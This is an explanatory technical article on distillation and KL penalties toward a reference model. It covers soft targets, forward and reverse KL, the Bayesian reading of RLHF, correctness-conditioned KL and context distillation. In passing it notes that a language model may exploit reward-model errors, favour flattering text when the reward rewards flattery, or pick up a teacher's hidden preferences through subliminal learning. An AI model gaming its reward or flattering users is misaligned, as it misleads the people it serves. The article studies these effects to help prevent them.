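# Distillation as implicit conditioning, and keeping a fine-tuned model close to a reference model

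## Teachers, students, reference models and the distances between them

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce what another network, the teacher, computes. Engineers invented it to make big models smaller. They now also use it to move the effect of extra text or data into a model's weights, so that the model behaves as if it had that information in its input. Distillation can also discourage unwanted changes to a model during training, by using an old copy of the model as the teacher.

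*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, contains a good example of the second job. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, and started from Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with about eight billion parameters. Before training, the model scored 18% on questions about the documents, which it had never seen, and 85% on IF-eval, a test of following instructions. Training on the documents alone raised the first score to 43% but unintentionally lowered the second to 45%. Mixing in 30% chat data made that drop smaller, with scores of 36% and 79%. The company then added a round of distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%.

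### What fine-tuning changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

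A model has many layers between its input and its logits, and each layer produces a vector of activations at every position in the text. This vector is called a representation, hidden state or feature. Two models can agree in their outputs but differ in their representations. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained students to match teachers of identical architecture and found low alignment between their representations, even when student and teacher had started from the same initial weights. Describing a model as "close to the old model" is therefore incomplete without specifying what is being compared, such as outputs or representations.

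Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The usual supervised version raises the probability of each next token in the example texts, and its loss (the number that training pushes down) contains no term for any other input. But every input runs through the same weights, so an update can change the model's behaviour on other inputs too. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem in a toy model with fixed representations and one trainable output layer. There, an update made for the new task also changes behaviour on the old one, and changes it more where the two tasks have similar representations. When a model loses earlier abilities as a result, this is called forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab did not find that the spare capacity of a large network limits the changes to inputs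 that look like the new data.

Zuin and colleagues measure the trade-off between learning a new task and keeping earlier abilities with two numbers. Acquisition is the accuracy gained on the new task, and retention is the change in accuracy on earlier abilities, averaged over five general benchmarks. Whether high acquisition with low retention means the training was bad depends on what the model's maker wanted to keep.

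### Soft targets

Distillation goes back to *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006). The best classifiers of the time were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of smaller ones, too large for a search engine or a hearing aid. The paper compressed these ensembles into single small models, usually with little loss in performance. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form.

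Hinton and colleagues train the student on the teacher's whole distribution, the soft target, instead of on a single label, because the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers carry information about how the teacher generalises. For a photograph labelled "BMW", for example, a trained classifier also gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot".

One difficulty is that a confident teacher's small probabilities are too small to affect the loss. The remedy is a temperature $T$, which divides the logits $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

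$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

In one of their examples, the teacher's output for a handwritten 2 puts "3" at one in a million and "7" at one in a billion. At $T=1$ a student learns next to nothing from either number. Raising the temperature to $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so at $T=20$, leaving the other seven digits aside, the target becomes roughly 0.54 for "2", 0.27 for "3" and 0.19 for "7". Now the student gets a usable signal that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to $T=1$ afterwards. (At very high temperatures the method reduces to matching the logits themselves, which Caruana's group had already done.)

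On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network trained on labels alone made 146 test errors and a large, heavily regularised one made 67. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because the bias of its output for "3" was far too low. After they raised that bias, it misread 14 and recognised the other 98.6%, although its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. They chose the size of the correction by its performance on the test set, which slightly inflates the result.

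Soft targets also leave a student unchanged if it already matches the teacher, which matters more for keeping a model close to a reference. At $T=1$ the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the target's, so it is exactly zero when the two are equal. If the target is instead a single token drawn from the same teacher, it is 1 for that token and 0 for everything else, so each example gives a nonzero gradient, and these gradients cancel only on average. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar effect when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers. Every practical learning rate lowered the instruction-following score, even though such training should change nothing. The company's tentative explanation is that finite batches move the model away from its starting point, after which the data no longer come from the model being trained.

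The student can also be trained to match the teacher's representations, by penalizing the difference between the two networks' vectors at a chosen layer, as in *A closer look at the training dynamics of knowledge distillation* (Miles and Mikolajczyk, 2023).

### Forward and reverse KL

To match distributions one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For a reference distribution $R$ and a student distribution $S$ over the same outcomes it comes in two directions:

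$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,S)=\sum_i R_i \ln\frac{R_i}{S_i} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R)=\sum_i S_i \ln\frac{S_i}{R_i}$$

Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Neither is a distance in the geometric sense, because swapping $R$ and $S$ changes the value.

Suppose a user asks for a summary. The reference model opens its reply with "Here" or "The" about equally often, and with "Sorry", the start of a refusal, 2% of the time. Student A almost never uses one of the two good openings, while Student B still uses both but refuses far too often.

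| | "Here" | "The" | "Sorry" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

A is about three times as far from the reference as B by forward KL, but B is farther by reverse KL. The ranking changes because forward KL weights each log ratio by its probability under the reference, while reverse KL weights it by its probability under A or B. A rarely opens with "The", which the reference does about half the time, and this adds $0.49 \times \ln(0.49/0.02) = 1.57$ to the forward KL. The same opening has a weight of only 0.02 in the reverse KL, so it has little effect there. B's extra refusals add $0.40 \times \ln(0.40/0.02) = 1.20$ to the reverse KL and almost nothing to the forward KL.

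Forward KL penalizes a student for failing to do things the reference does, and reverse KL penalizes it for doing things the reference does not. Forward KL becomes infinite if the student gives zero probability to something the reference does, and reverse KL becomes infinite in the opposite case. The literature calls forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. These penalties alone would favour forward KL for preserving old skills and reverse KL for preventing new misbehaviour. However, Zuin and colleagues found that switching from reverse to forward KL reduced retention somewhat on Qwen2.5-7B and not at all on Ministral 3 3B, a smaller model from another family.

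For whole answers, the KL is a sum of such token-by-token terms, averaged over text generated by the teacher for forward KL and by the student for reverse KL. Using the student's text makes the training on-policy. In practice, the direction of the KL and the source of the text can be chosen separately, since one can compute a forward KL at each token of the student's text. Zuin and colleagues vary the two separately.

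The company-documents case used both directions of KL. The chat data in the 30% mix were answers that Qwen3-8B itself had generated, and fine-tuning on a model's samples minimises the forward KL to that model, up to a constant and the sampling noise just described. The later repair used reverse KL on the student's own text. The rise from 79% to 83% doesn't show that reverse KL works better, because the repair was applied in addition to the mix, not instead of it.

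### A source of new behaviour, or an anchor

These formulas apply wherever the teacher comes from. In a mathematics experiment from the same Thinking Machines Lab report, the student was the base version of Qwen3-8B, before its maker's training for chat and reasoning. The lab had fine-tuned it on 400,000 prompts with another model's solutions, and it scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. About 150 steps of distillation with reverse KL raised the score to 70%. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, the same network as in the documents experiment, but here it had an ability that the student lacked rather than one that the student had just lost.

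A teacher of the first kind is a source of new behaviour. One of the second kind is an anchor, and a fixed copy of the model from before fine-tuning is called a reference model. The anchor can come in afterwards, as a repair, or it can act during fine-tuning as a KL penalty:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the new task} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When the new task is to maximise a reward, the best possible $S$ has a simple closed form. Reinforcement learning software often includes this penalty already, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that changing the one line that names the reference model can turn such software into a distillation program.

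The teacher still needs different qualities as a source than as an anchor. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a source needs more than a higher score. It must offer capabilities beyond what the student met in its own training, and its patterns of reasoning must be compatible with the student's. An anchor offers nothing new, and matching it passes on its gaps in knowledge as strongly as its skills. Qwen3-8B could only guess about the company's documents, so matching it on questions about them would have trained the student to guess again. The company therefore ran the repair on general chat prompts. The repair depended heavily on this choice of comparison inputs, the inputs on which the loss compares the two models.

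A teacher can also transmit more than its user intended. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog had a teacher model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. They call this subliminal learning and report that it happens only when the teacher and student share a base model. A reference model always meets this condition, but a teacher may not, so it needs to be checked.

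### Two senses of conditioning

For distillation, the useful meaning of "implicit conditioning" is training a model to behave as if it had received information that is absent from its input. The term is not established, and *ChiroDiff* (2023), a paper on generating drawings and handwriting, uses it for the unrelated technique of adding noise to an example and having a trained model remove the noise to produce a similar example. Even in the distillation sense, "conditioning" covers two different operations.

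One is conditioning on evidence, as in Bayes' rule. We multiply each outcome's probability by how likely the evidence would be under that outcome, then rescale. For example, if "The" openings please a reader 80% of the time and the other two each do so 20% of the time, learning that the reader was pleased changes the reference model's probabilities in the table to 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets KL-penalised training this way, with the reference model as the prior and the assumption that the outputs are optimal as the evidence. In this interpretation, training revises the model's existing distribution rather than making up for a missing input.

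The other is conditioning on an input that the student does not receive. The teacher gets a question $x$ together with some privileged context $c$, the student gets $x$ alone, and the loss makes their outputs match. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015) described an early version, in which the teacher learns from a richer description of each example than the student will ever have. With forward KL, the best the student can do is to average the teacher over everything that $c$ might have been:

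$$S(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, R(y \mid x, c)$$

The student can in principle match the teacher exactly if $c$ is always the same, like a fixed set of instructions, because there is nothing to average, but not if $c$ varies in ways that $x$ does not reveal. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026) analyzes the second case for robots whose teacher also receives information about the future. If the teacher reaches left in half the recordings and right in the other half, for reasons the current camera image does not show, the student's best policy is to choose each side with probability 1/2. The loss then never falls below $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however long the training runs.

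The two senses of conditioning coincide if a language model is a probability distribution over all text, because putting $c$ in its prompt is then conditioning on the evidence that those tokens occurred. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes this view and counts any mechanism that yields a conditional of the pretrained distribution as conditioning, not only prompting. But a reader's approval is not a piece of text in the prompt, and a network's response to a prompt need not obey Bayes' rule for anything outside the text itself, so results about one sense don't automatically apply to the other.

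Zuin and colleagues' arithmetic task involves both a missing input and a reference model. The model has to work in base nine without any mention of it in the problem. For $(153-140)+(-3-(-2-(-8)))$ the ordinary answer is 4. In base nine the first bracket comes to "13", which stands for twelve, so the answer is 3. The teacher receives the problem and its worked base-nine solution, while the student receives only the problem. Both start from identical weights. The same rule underlies every solution, so the student can in principle learn it and lose nothing to averaging over the different solutions.

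When the teacher stays frozen, it is the reference model with extra text in its prompt. The single loss then plausibly teaches the student at the tokens where the solution makes a difference and anchors it to the reference model everywhere else. The anchoring can also hinder learning, because a frozen teacher with one worked solution in its prompt may still assign considerable probability to base-ten arithmetic. On Qwen2.5-7B, Zuin and colleagues instead updated the teacher's weights slowly, as an exponential moving average of the student's. At the best rate they tried, base-nine accuracy was 42 points higher than with the frozen teacher, and retention was 0.6 points lower.

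## The penalty toward a reference model as Bayesian conditioning

Developers mostly use KL penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, and then fine-tune the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes errors, and a language model that learns only from its score may exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for also penalising departures from a reference model, often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For a single prompt, with $r(y)$ as the reward for reply $y$, training then maximises

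$$J(S)=\sum_y S(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R)$$

No program can sum over every possible reply, so it estimates the penalty from replies sampled from the student. The penalty for each token is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the reference's. A token with probability 0.5 under the student and 0.05 under the reference has a penalty of $2.3\beta$, and if the probabilities are swapped, the penalty is $-2.3\beta$. Averaged over the student's text, the penalty is never negative. The reward usually arrives only once, at the end of the reply.

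### The best distribution for a given reward

With no penalty, the best $S$ puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward, so it gives the same reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

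With $\beta$ above zero the optimum changes, and finding it takes only a little algebra. Multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescale so that the results sum to one, and call the new distribution $P^*$:

$$P^*(y)=\frac{R(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y R(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{P^*(y)}{R(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective makes $R$ cancel:

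$$J(S)=\beta\ln Z+\beta\sum_y S(y)\ln\frac{P^*(y)}{R(y)}-\beta\sum_y S(y)\ln\frac{S(y)}{R(y)}=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,P^*)$$

$Z$ depends on the reference and the rewards but not on $S$. The remaining KL is zero when $S=P^*$ and positive otherwise, so $P^*$ is the only optimum. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) applies the same identity to several reference models, replacing $R$ with a weighted geometric mean of the references.

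Suppose a prompt has three possible replies.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, $\beta=4$ | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At $\beta=1$ the weights before rescaling are $0.6$, $0.3e=0.82$ and $0.1e^2=0.74$, and dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the row in the table. The objective at this optimum is $\ln 2.15=0.77$. Without fine-tuning, the objective is 0.50, the model's average reward. A model that always gives reply 3 gets a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\ln(1/0.1)=2.30$, so its objective is −0.30, which is lower than without fine-tuning.

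The ratio $P^*(a)/P^*(b)$ equals the ratio of the two replies' reference probabilities times $e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$. So two replies with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the reference model, and a reply with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but a reply with reference probability one in a billion needs a reward about $21\beta$ higher to become as likely as a reply that the reference model gives almost always.

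The formula gives a nonzero probability to every reply that the reference can give, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents collapse. But nonzero probabilities don't guarantee much variety. At $\beta=0.25$, the student gives reply 3 in 95% of cases. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more accurately that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

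### The reference as a prior

The formula for $P^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $R$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability of some evidence given each reply. A probability can't exceed one, so Korbak, Perez and Buckley assume rewards of zero or less. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example meets this condition without changing $P^*$, because the constant cancels in the rescaling. At $\beta=1$ the evidence has probability 0.14, 0.37 or 1 under the three replies, and the posterior probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At $\beta=4$ the evidence has probability 0.61, 0.78 or 1. These values are closer together, so the evidence is weaker and the posterior stays nearer the prior. The earlier example of the pleased reader used this formula with rewards of $\ln 0.8$ and $\ln 0.2$ and $\beta=1$.

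The evidence being conditioned on depends on the reward. If $r(y)$ is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at $\beta=1$ the optimum is the reference's distribution over texts given that the text is inoffensive. A reward model's score doesn't come with such an event, so Korbak, Perez and Buckley define one, called optimality, and set its probability to $e^{r}$. The algebra works for any reward, including a badly mistaken one, so the Bayesian reading gives no independent reason to trust the result. For example, if the reward model scores flattery highly, $P^*$ is still a valid posterior, but it favors flattering texts.

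They argue that the Bayesian reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective, since without the penalty the objective has no posterior as its target. The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, and either can go wrong on its own. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, adds that one can fold the penalty into the reward, but the new reward then depends on the model's own probabilities and changes as the model trains, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward.

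*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to avoid fine-tuning the language model. The method takes a fixed model as the prior and runs several attempts at a task in parallel. A smaller trained network predicts how much reward each unfinished attempt will earn, and at intervals the program drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. With enough attempts and an accurate enough predictor, the remaining attempts approximate samples from $P^*$. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, this method did better than prompting alone. Given enough computation per task, it also outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

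Ordinary, all-or-nothing conditioning is a limit of the same formula. Suppose a developer wants a model that never swears and otherwise writes as before. The developer gives each reply without a curse a reward of 0 and each reply with one a reward of $-c$. As $c/\beta$ grows, the multiplier for replies with a curse falls to zero while the multiplier for the others stays at one, so in the limit only the replies without a curse remain, with their relative probabilities unchanged. (Korbak, Perez and Buckley print the 0 and the 1 in their version of this example the wrong way round, but their text makes the intention clear.) If reply 1 contained the curse, the probabilities of replies 2 and 3 would rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every reply that contains a curse produces the same distribution without training.

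Another way to get hard conditioning is to hold the rewards fixed and shrink $\beta$ toward zero. The optimum then approaches the reference conditioned on the reply having the highest reward. If several replies tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative probabilities under the reference. Setting $\beta$ to exactly zero no longer guarantees this, because any split among the tied replies then scores equally well.

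### Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward. It has example replies, and $D(y)$ can stand for the share of examples that show reply $y$. Adding a forward-KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ gives a loss to minimise:

$$L(S)=-\sum_y D(y)\ln S(y)+\lambda\sum_y R(y)\ln\frac{R(y)}{S(y)}$$

The part $R\ln R$ does not involve $S$, so it drops out as a constant. What remains is $-\sum_y \left(D(y)+\lambda R(y)\right)\ln S(y)$. The bracket sums to $1+\lambda$ over all replies, and dividing by that makes it a probability distribution:

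$$M(y)=\frac{D(y)+\lambda R(y)}{1+\lambda}$$

The loss is thus a constant plus $(1+\lambda)$ times the cross-entropy between $M$ and $S$, which is smallest when $S=M$. The optimum is a mixture of the data and the reference. If every training example shows reply 3, the results are:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimum, $\lambda=1$ | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
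| Optimum, $\lambda=4$ | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Researchers used this penalty for speech recognition long before they used it for chatbots. In *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2013), Yu, Yao and colleagues adapted a network with a huge number of parameters to small amounts of speech while keeping its outputs close to those of the unadapted network. *Speaker Adaptation for Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) points out that such a penalty amounts to ordinary training on a target that interpolates between the correct label and the unadapted model's output. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) proves the same result for the individual tokens of a language model.

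Unlike $P^*$, the mixture can include a reply that the reference never gives, with a probability of up to $1/(1+\lambda)$, if the reply appears in the data. Every reply also keeps at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference probability. If the developer wants to remove reply 1, $\lambda=1$ still leaves it with at least half its reference probability, however many good examples the data contain. The reverse-KL objective has no such floor. For example, a reward of −10 at $\beta=1$ divides a reply's weight by about 22,000.

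The mixture $M$ can still be derived from Bayes' rule if we treat the reply probabilities themselves as unknown. With a Dirichlet prior worth $\lambda$ imaginary examples from the reference for each real one, their posterior mean is exactly $M$. The training examples are then evidence about those probabilities, whereas Korbak, Perez and Buckley condition the reply itself on being good.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses a mixture whose reference is the current model, so the reference changes during training. At each stage, the target gives weight $1-\alpha$ to the current model and $\alpha$ to the distribution that supervised fine-tuning aims for. The target's KL from the current model is at most $\alpha$ times that of the fine-tuning distribution. The proof uses only convexity, so the bound also holds for a fixed reference. In the three-reply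 example with $\lambda=1$, which corresponds to $\alpha=1/2$, the data's KL from the reference is 2.30, so the bound is 1.15, and the mixture's KL is 0.63.

Combining a reward with a forward-KL penalty gives a different optimum. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), it is $\beta R(y)/(c-r(y))$, where the constant $c$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives this optimum and compares it with the reverse-KL one. For the three replies at $\beta=1$, the formula gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, whereas reply 3 had 0.34 under reverse KL. At $\beta=0.1$ it puts 94% on reply 3, despite forward KL's reputation for preserving variety. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) writes fine-tuning as forward KL to the data plus reverse KL to the reference, and the optimum of that sum is in general neither a mixture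 nor a reward-based posterior. Identifying the optimum of a training run with a KL penalty therefore requires knowing the direction of the KL and the rest of the loss.

### Why training misses the optimum

These formulas assume that $S$ can be any distribution and that training continues until the objective can't improve further, but neither assumption holds for a language model. Sampling from $P^*$ one token at a time requires multiplying each candidate token's reference probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the reply after that token. That average is hard to compute even once, and Hwang and colleagues call exact sampling intractable for long tasks. A trained network has to approximate the average for every prompt with the same weights.

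Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that the network may be unable to represent the posterior. Training can then reach, at best, the closest approximation the network can represent, and it may not reach even that. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) explains that gradient descent on a reverse KL can converge to an inferior peak of the target when the model cannot represent the whole target.

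Early stopping causes a further departure, as the three replies show. Suppose a program adjusts their logits directly, starting from the reference. The penalty has no gradient there, because student and reference are identical, so the first step is the same for every $\beta$. The gradient for each logit is the reply's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward, 0.5. This is $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ for reply 2 and $0.1\times1.5=0.15$ for reply 3. Both logits rise equally, so reply 2 remains three times as likely as reply 3, although reply 3 has twice the reward. In $P^*$ that ratio is below three for every finite $\beta$ (2.3 at $\beta=4$ and 1.1 at $\beta=1$). A run that stops soon after the start has moved toward better replies and stays near the reference mainly because it took few steps, but its distribution is not the posterior for any $\beta$.

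A very confident reference can also make training fail. In control tasks, *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference policy's average action fixed at a level that gave 60% of the best performance and narrowed the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the KL and the gradients exploded and returns fell. The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this failure because it doesn't describe whether training can reach that optimum.

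The formula for $P^*$ partly explains a regularity that Korbak, Perez and Buckley list as something their account does not yet explain. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model. For small departures, this follows from $P^*$. If $V$ is the variance of the reward under the reference, the gain in reward is about $V/\beta$ and the KL is about $V/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is about $\sqrt{2V\cdot\mathrm{KL}}$. At $\beta=4$ in the example, this predicts a gain of 0.118, and the true gain is 0.122. The explanation is only partial because Bai's group tracked the relationship over the course of training, while this calculation varies $\beta$ at the optimum.

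### Splitting the penalty by correctness

Researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Nanyang Technological University asked which part of a KL penalty obstructs learning. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) they consider tasks where a program can mark each reply right or wrong. Let $q$ be the reference's probability of being right and $z$ the student's. Write $R^+$ and $R^-$ for the reference's distributions over right and wrong replies separately, and likewise $S^+$ and $S^-$ for the student. The forward KL over all replies then splits exactly:

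$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,S)=\left[q\ln\frac{q}{z}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-z}\right]+q\,\mathrm{KL}(R^+\|S^+)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(R^-\|S^-)$$

The bracket compares only how often the two models are right. Suppose replies 2 and 3 are both correct, so $q=0.4$, and a student learns to be right 90% of the time while keeping the 3:1 ratio between them. Its probabilities are 0.10, 0.675 and 0.225. The forward KL is 0.75, and all of it comes from the bracket, so the student is penalized entirely for being right more often.

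The researchers also blame the last term, which ties the student to the reference's particular mistakes, but their proof gives it a smaller role. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum under either direction of KL leaves $R^+$ and $R^-$ unchanged. Both conditional terms are therefore zero, and the bracket accounts for the whole shortfall from perfect accuracy. At $\beta=1$, the student in the example would be right 64% of the time under reverse KL and 63% under forward KL. The last term could still matter in a network that uses the same weights for many replies.

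The proposed method, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), penalises only $\mathrm{KL}(R^+\|S^+)$. For any positive $\beta$, the optimal student is always right and divides its probability among right answers in the same proportions as the reference, which is hard conditioning on correctness. To estimate the penalty, a program stores correct answers from the reference and samples new ones from the student. Training raises the probability of the stored answers and lowers that of the student's own correct answers. Together, these changes adjust the proportions among right answers without pushing total accuracy up or down. When none of the student's eight attempts is correct, training only raises the probability of the stored answers.

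The team first tried this on an artificial problem with 200 actions, 12 of them correct for any given input. At settings where the penalties ended near 96% correctness, CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use. The team then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics for 200 steps, then on general chat for another 600 or 800. The model after the mathematics stage served as the reference, and the penalty applied only to a store of up to 512 mathematics prompts. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, followed by the chat score from a reward model.

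| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Reverse KL, all replies | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Forward KL, all replies | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Forward KL, correct replies only | 36.8 / 69.3 | 52.2 / 36.7 | 62.2 / 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

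Each of the forward penalties preserves much of the model's mathematical skill, and at each model size their mathematics scores differ by about a point or less. CoKL's main advantage is in chat on the smallest model, where it scores five points above forward KL on correct replies. At 4B that lead is 0.2 points in chat and 0.04 in mathematics, which could easily be noise. The researchers also rescale the two skills and average them. On the rescaled scores, the model before chat training gets 100 in mathematics and 0 in chat, and the model trained on chat without a penalty gets 0 in mathematics and 100 in chat. CoKL's average is 2.4, 2.4 and 1.4 points above that of the next-best method, from the smallest model to the largest. The researchers acknowledge that the methods converge at 4B, where there is less forgetting to prevent.

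At 4B, a reverse-KL penalty toward a model that scores 70% in mathematics left the student at 24%, far below the 56% it reached with no penalty. No formula for the optimum predicts this. The team chose its coefficients (0.001 for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL) on the 1.7B model and reused them at the other sizes, so poor tuning or unstable training is a more likely cause than the direction of the KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite ranking on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with reverse KL ahead of forward KL, but it measured mathematics while the model was being trained on it, rather than after the model had moved on to other training. Its results also changed with the formula used to estimate the KL from samples.

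A larger problem is that CoKL's theory and its main experiment concern different situations. The theory applies the reward and the penalty to the same prompts, where the reference is often wrong and the bracket holds the student back. In the experiment, the reward comes from chat and the penalty from mathematics, where the reference is the better model and the bracket would pull the student's accuracy back up. The team tested a one-sided version of this by adding a term that acts only when the student's accuracy falls below the reference's. Mathematics did not consistently improve, and chat scores dropped at all three sizes. Something does obstruct learning here, but it acts through weights that both tasks share, which the theory leaves out because its formula optimises the replies to each prompt separately.

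## Training a model to behave as if it had read a prompt

Unlike a KL penalty, context distillation compares two models that are given different prompts. A developer makes two copies of a model and gives one of them, the teacher, some extra text before the user's question, such as a page of instructions. The student sees only the question and is trained to match the teacher's next-token distribution at each position in the answer. If this succeeds, the student answers as the original model would have with the instructions in its prompt, so the developer can leave them out.

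The copies start with identical weights, so at first their predictions differ only because of the extra text. Suppose the instructions specify metric units. After "The bridge is 300", the teacher strongly favours "metres" and the student may favour "feet", so the loss raises the student's probability of "metres". In a sentence about the bridge's architect, the two distributions are almost the same and the gradient is close to zero. As in the base-nine example, the loss changes the student's predictions at a few tokens and keeps them close to the original model's elsewhere.

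*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) traces how researchers have used the method. In 2021 Askell and colleagues built one fixed prompt about desirable behaviour into a model's weights. In 2022 Snell and colleagues varied the context between training examples. Their teacher saw worked examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the student learned to give the same answer without the examples or the reasoning. Later methods put new facts or correct solutions into the teacher's context, so the student learns things the original model did not know.

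### When the hidden context varies

When the context varies and can't be inferred from the question, a single student distribution has to approximate several teacher distributions, and the direction of the KL divergence determines how it compromises between them.

For a given question, let $w_c$ be the probability of context $c$ and $R_c(y)$ the teacher's probability of reply $y$ with that context. The forward-KL loss is

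$$\sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{KL}(R_c\,\|\,S)=\sum_c w_c\sum_y R_c(y)\ln R_c(y)-\sum_y\Big(\sum_c w_c R_c(y)\Big)\ln S(y)$$

The first part does not involve $S$. The second is the cross-entropy between the teacher's average distribution and the student's, which is smallest when the two distributions are equal. The student therefore learns the ordinary average, $\sum_c w_c R_c(y)$.

Reverse KL gives a different result:

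$$\sum_c w_c\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R_c)=\sum_y S(y)\Big[\ln S(y)-\sum_c w_c\ln R_c(y)\Big]$$

The weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean. Rescaling that mean so that it sums to one gives

$$G(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_c R_c(y)^{w_c},\qquad Z=\sum_y\prod_c R_c(y)^{w_c}$$

and the loss becomes $\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,G)-\ln Z$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $S$, the optimum is $S=G$. The same geometric mean appeared earlier for a student with several reference models, and here the several distributions come from one model with several prompts.

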